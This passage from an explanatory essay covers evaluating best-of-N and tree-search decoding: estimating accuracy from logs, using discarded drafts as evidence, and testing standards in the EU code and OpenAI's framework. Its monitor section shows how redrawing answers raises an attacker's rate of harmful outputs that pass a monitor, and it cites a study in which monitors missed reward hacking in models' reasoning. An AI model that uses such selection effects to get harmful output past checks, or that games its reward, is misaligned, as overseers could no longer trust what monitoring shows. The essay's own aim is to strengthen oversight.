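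Each logged answer gets a weight *w*, the factor by which best-of-N would change its probability, which the operator estimates from the fresh samples as described earlier. Averaging the weighted outcomes would already give a valid estimate, but a noisy one. The researchers therefore add a model that predicts outcomes, and calculate for each prompt

$$\hat v + w\,(y - \hat\mu)$$

where $\hat v$ is the predicted outcome of best-of-N's choice, *y* is the logged outcome and $\hat\mu$ is the prediction for the logged answer. If the prediction model is too optimistic, $\hat v$ is too high, but *y* − $\hat\mu$ is too low by an amount that cancels this out on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even with a poor prediction model, although a better one makes it more precise.

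The result is valid only if the logged answers are plain samples from the same model that supplies the fresh ones, so an unannounced update by the provider would invalidate it. The operator must also fix the scorer and the prediction model without using the log, and draw at least N − 1 fresh samples per prompt.

Precision falls quickly as N grows, because best-of-N mostly returns answers that plain sampling rarely produces. The formula for the weights implies that *n* logged prompts give about as much precision as $n(2N-1)/N^2$ equally weighted ones. For 3,973 prompts, that is about 480 at N = 16 and 31 at N = 256. The researchers measured about 25 at N = 256 in their experiment on school word problems. At that N, their nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals were 13 to 36 percentage points wide and contained the true accuracy only 75 to 90 per cent of the time.

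They also used the estimates to choose N. The cautious version of their rule leaves N at 1 unless the lower confidence bound shows an improvement. The next table shows a case where a weak reward model scored a strong base model's answers, so the best choice was no selection.

| How the operator chooses N | Average change in accuracy, percentage points | Runs that chose a harmful N |
|---|---|---|
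| Always 256 | −1.50 | 100% |
| Highest estimate | −0.82 | 73% |
| Cautious rule | −0.19 | 14% |
| Cautious rule, without the prediction model | 0.00 | 1% |

In theory, the cautious rule chooses a harmful N at most about 5 per cent of the time when the log is large. Here it did so 14 per cent of the time, so nearly 4,000 prompts were not enough. Leaving out the prediction model was safer in this case, but it lost much more of the benefit when the reward model was good.

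The method is even less suited to rare harm. With the equivalent of 25 observations, an operator would usually miss a failure that affects 1 per cent of answers. The method could still help detect common problems such as sycophancy, if the log contains reliable labels for them.

### When the monitor also selects

A monitor is a model or program that checks answers for harm. Operators can use its score to measure how safe a system is, or to choose which answer the system returns. Using the same monitor for both makes the measurement much less informative.

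Suppose an attacker has found a prompt that the base model answers harmfully 90 per cent of the time, and the monitor passes every harmless answer and 5 per cent of harmful ones. If the system draws one answer and refuses when the monitor flags it, the attacker gets a harmful answer 4.5 per cent of the time. If the system instead draws up to 16 answers and returns the first that passes, the attacker gets a harmful answer 28.5 per cent of the time, because each redraw gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake.

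The selected answers are still much safer than the base model's. But all of them have passed the monitor, including the 31 per cent that are harmful, so checking them again with the same monitor reveals nothing. The operator needs a second monitor that has no influence on the selection. If it makes half of the same mistakes as the first, it will catch only half of these harmful answers.

This argument concerns mistakes the monitor already makes and requires no change in the model. Training raises a separate problem. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that after training on a faulty reward, monitors that read models' visible reasoning often failed to notice reward hacking. Selection at decoding time might have a similar effect if a score for the reasoning helps to choose the answer, but this is inferred from the training result. The effect should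 be weaker with best-of-N, which can make any output at most N times as likely, whereas training has no such limit. If developers then train the model on the selected answers, the evidence from training applies directly.

### Discarded drafts as evidence

One reply to these concerns is that a system that searches gives overseers more to examine. Best-of-16, for example, produces 16 scored drafts instead of a single answer. With the attacker's prompt above, the monitor would flag about 14 of the 16 drafts on average. With a prompt that the model answers harmfully 1 per cent of the time, the monitor would flag at least one draft in only about one query in seven. An operator who logs all the drafts can therefore recognise the attack even when the monitor passes the answer sent to the user.

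The monitor's scores can be interpreted as usual here because the operator counts every draft, not just the winner. In best-of-N, the drafts are also independent samples from the base model on real prompts. If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers, a million queries with 16 drafts each would produce about 16 examples of it, compared with about one under plain sampling. Someone still has to recognise these examples, and the monitor will miss the same kinds of harm in drafts as in final answers.

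The drafts can also supply the data that Schweisthal and colleagues' method needs. For each query, the operator would have people check one randomly chosen draft and would use the other drafts to estimate that draft's rank. People would check a random draft rather than the answer the user saw because the method requires plain samples.

The branches of a tree search are harder to interpret because the search samples most heavily where its scorer gives high values, so the share of harmful branches may be far above or below the base model's rate. Particle methods can correct for this with their weights, but ordinary tree search has no equivalent. An operator can estimate the base model's rate by also drawing a few samples without search on a small share of queries.

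### Which configuration the rules cover

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, agree to test the most advanced models with methods that draw out their full abilities, including extra test-time compute, scaffolding and tools. The tests should at least match what relevant malicious users could achieve, and also match how the company expects people to use the model. For monitoring after release, companies should give outside evaluators access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations.

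The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly called for capability tests at the highest-capability settings, with the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

A model that searches needs a different test for each of the code's two standards. To match a malicious user, testers should draw many answers and select the most harmful, as anyone with the weights could. To match expected use, they should run the company's own scorer at the planned N or search budget, with its safeguards on. Neither result can replace the other. The second holds only for the settings tested, so the company should repeat that test if it later raises N from 4 to 64 or replaces the scorer, even if the weights stay the same.
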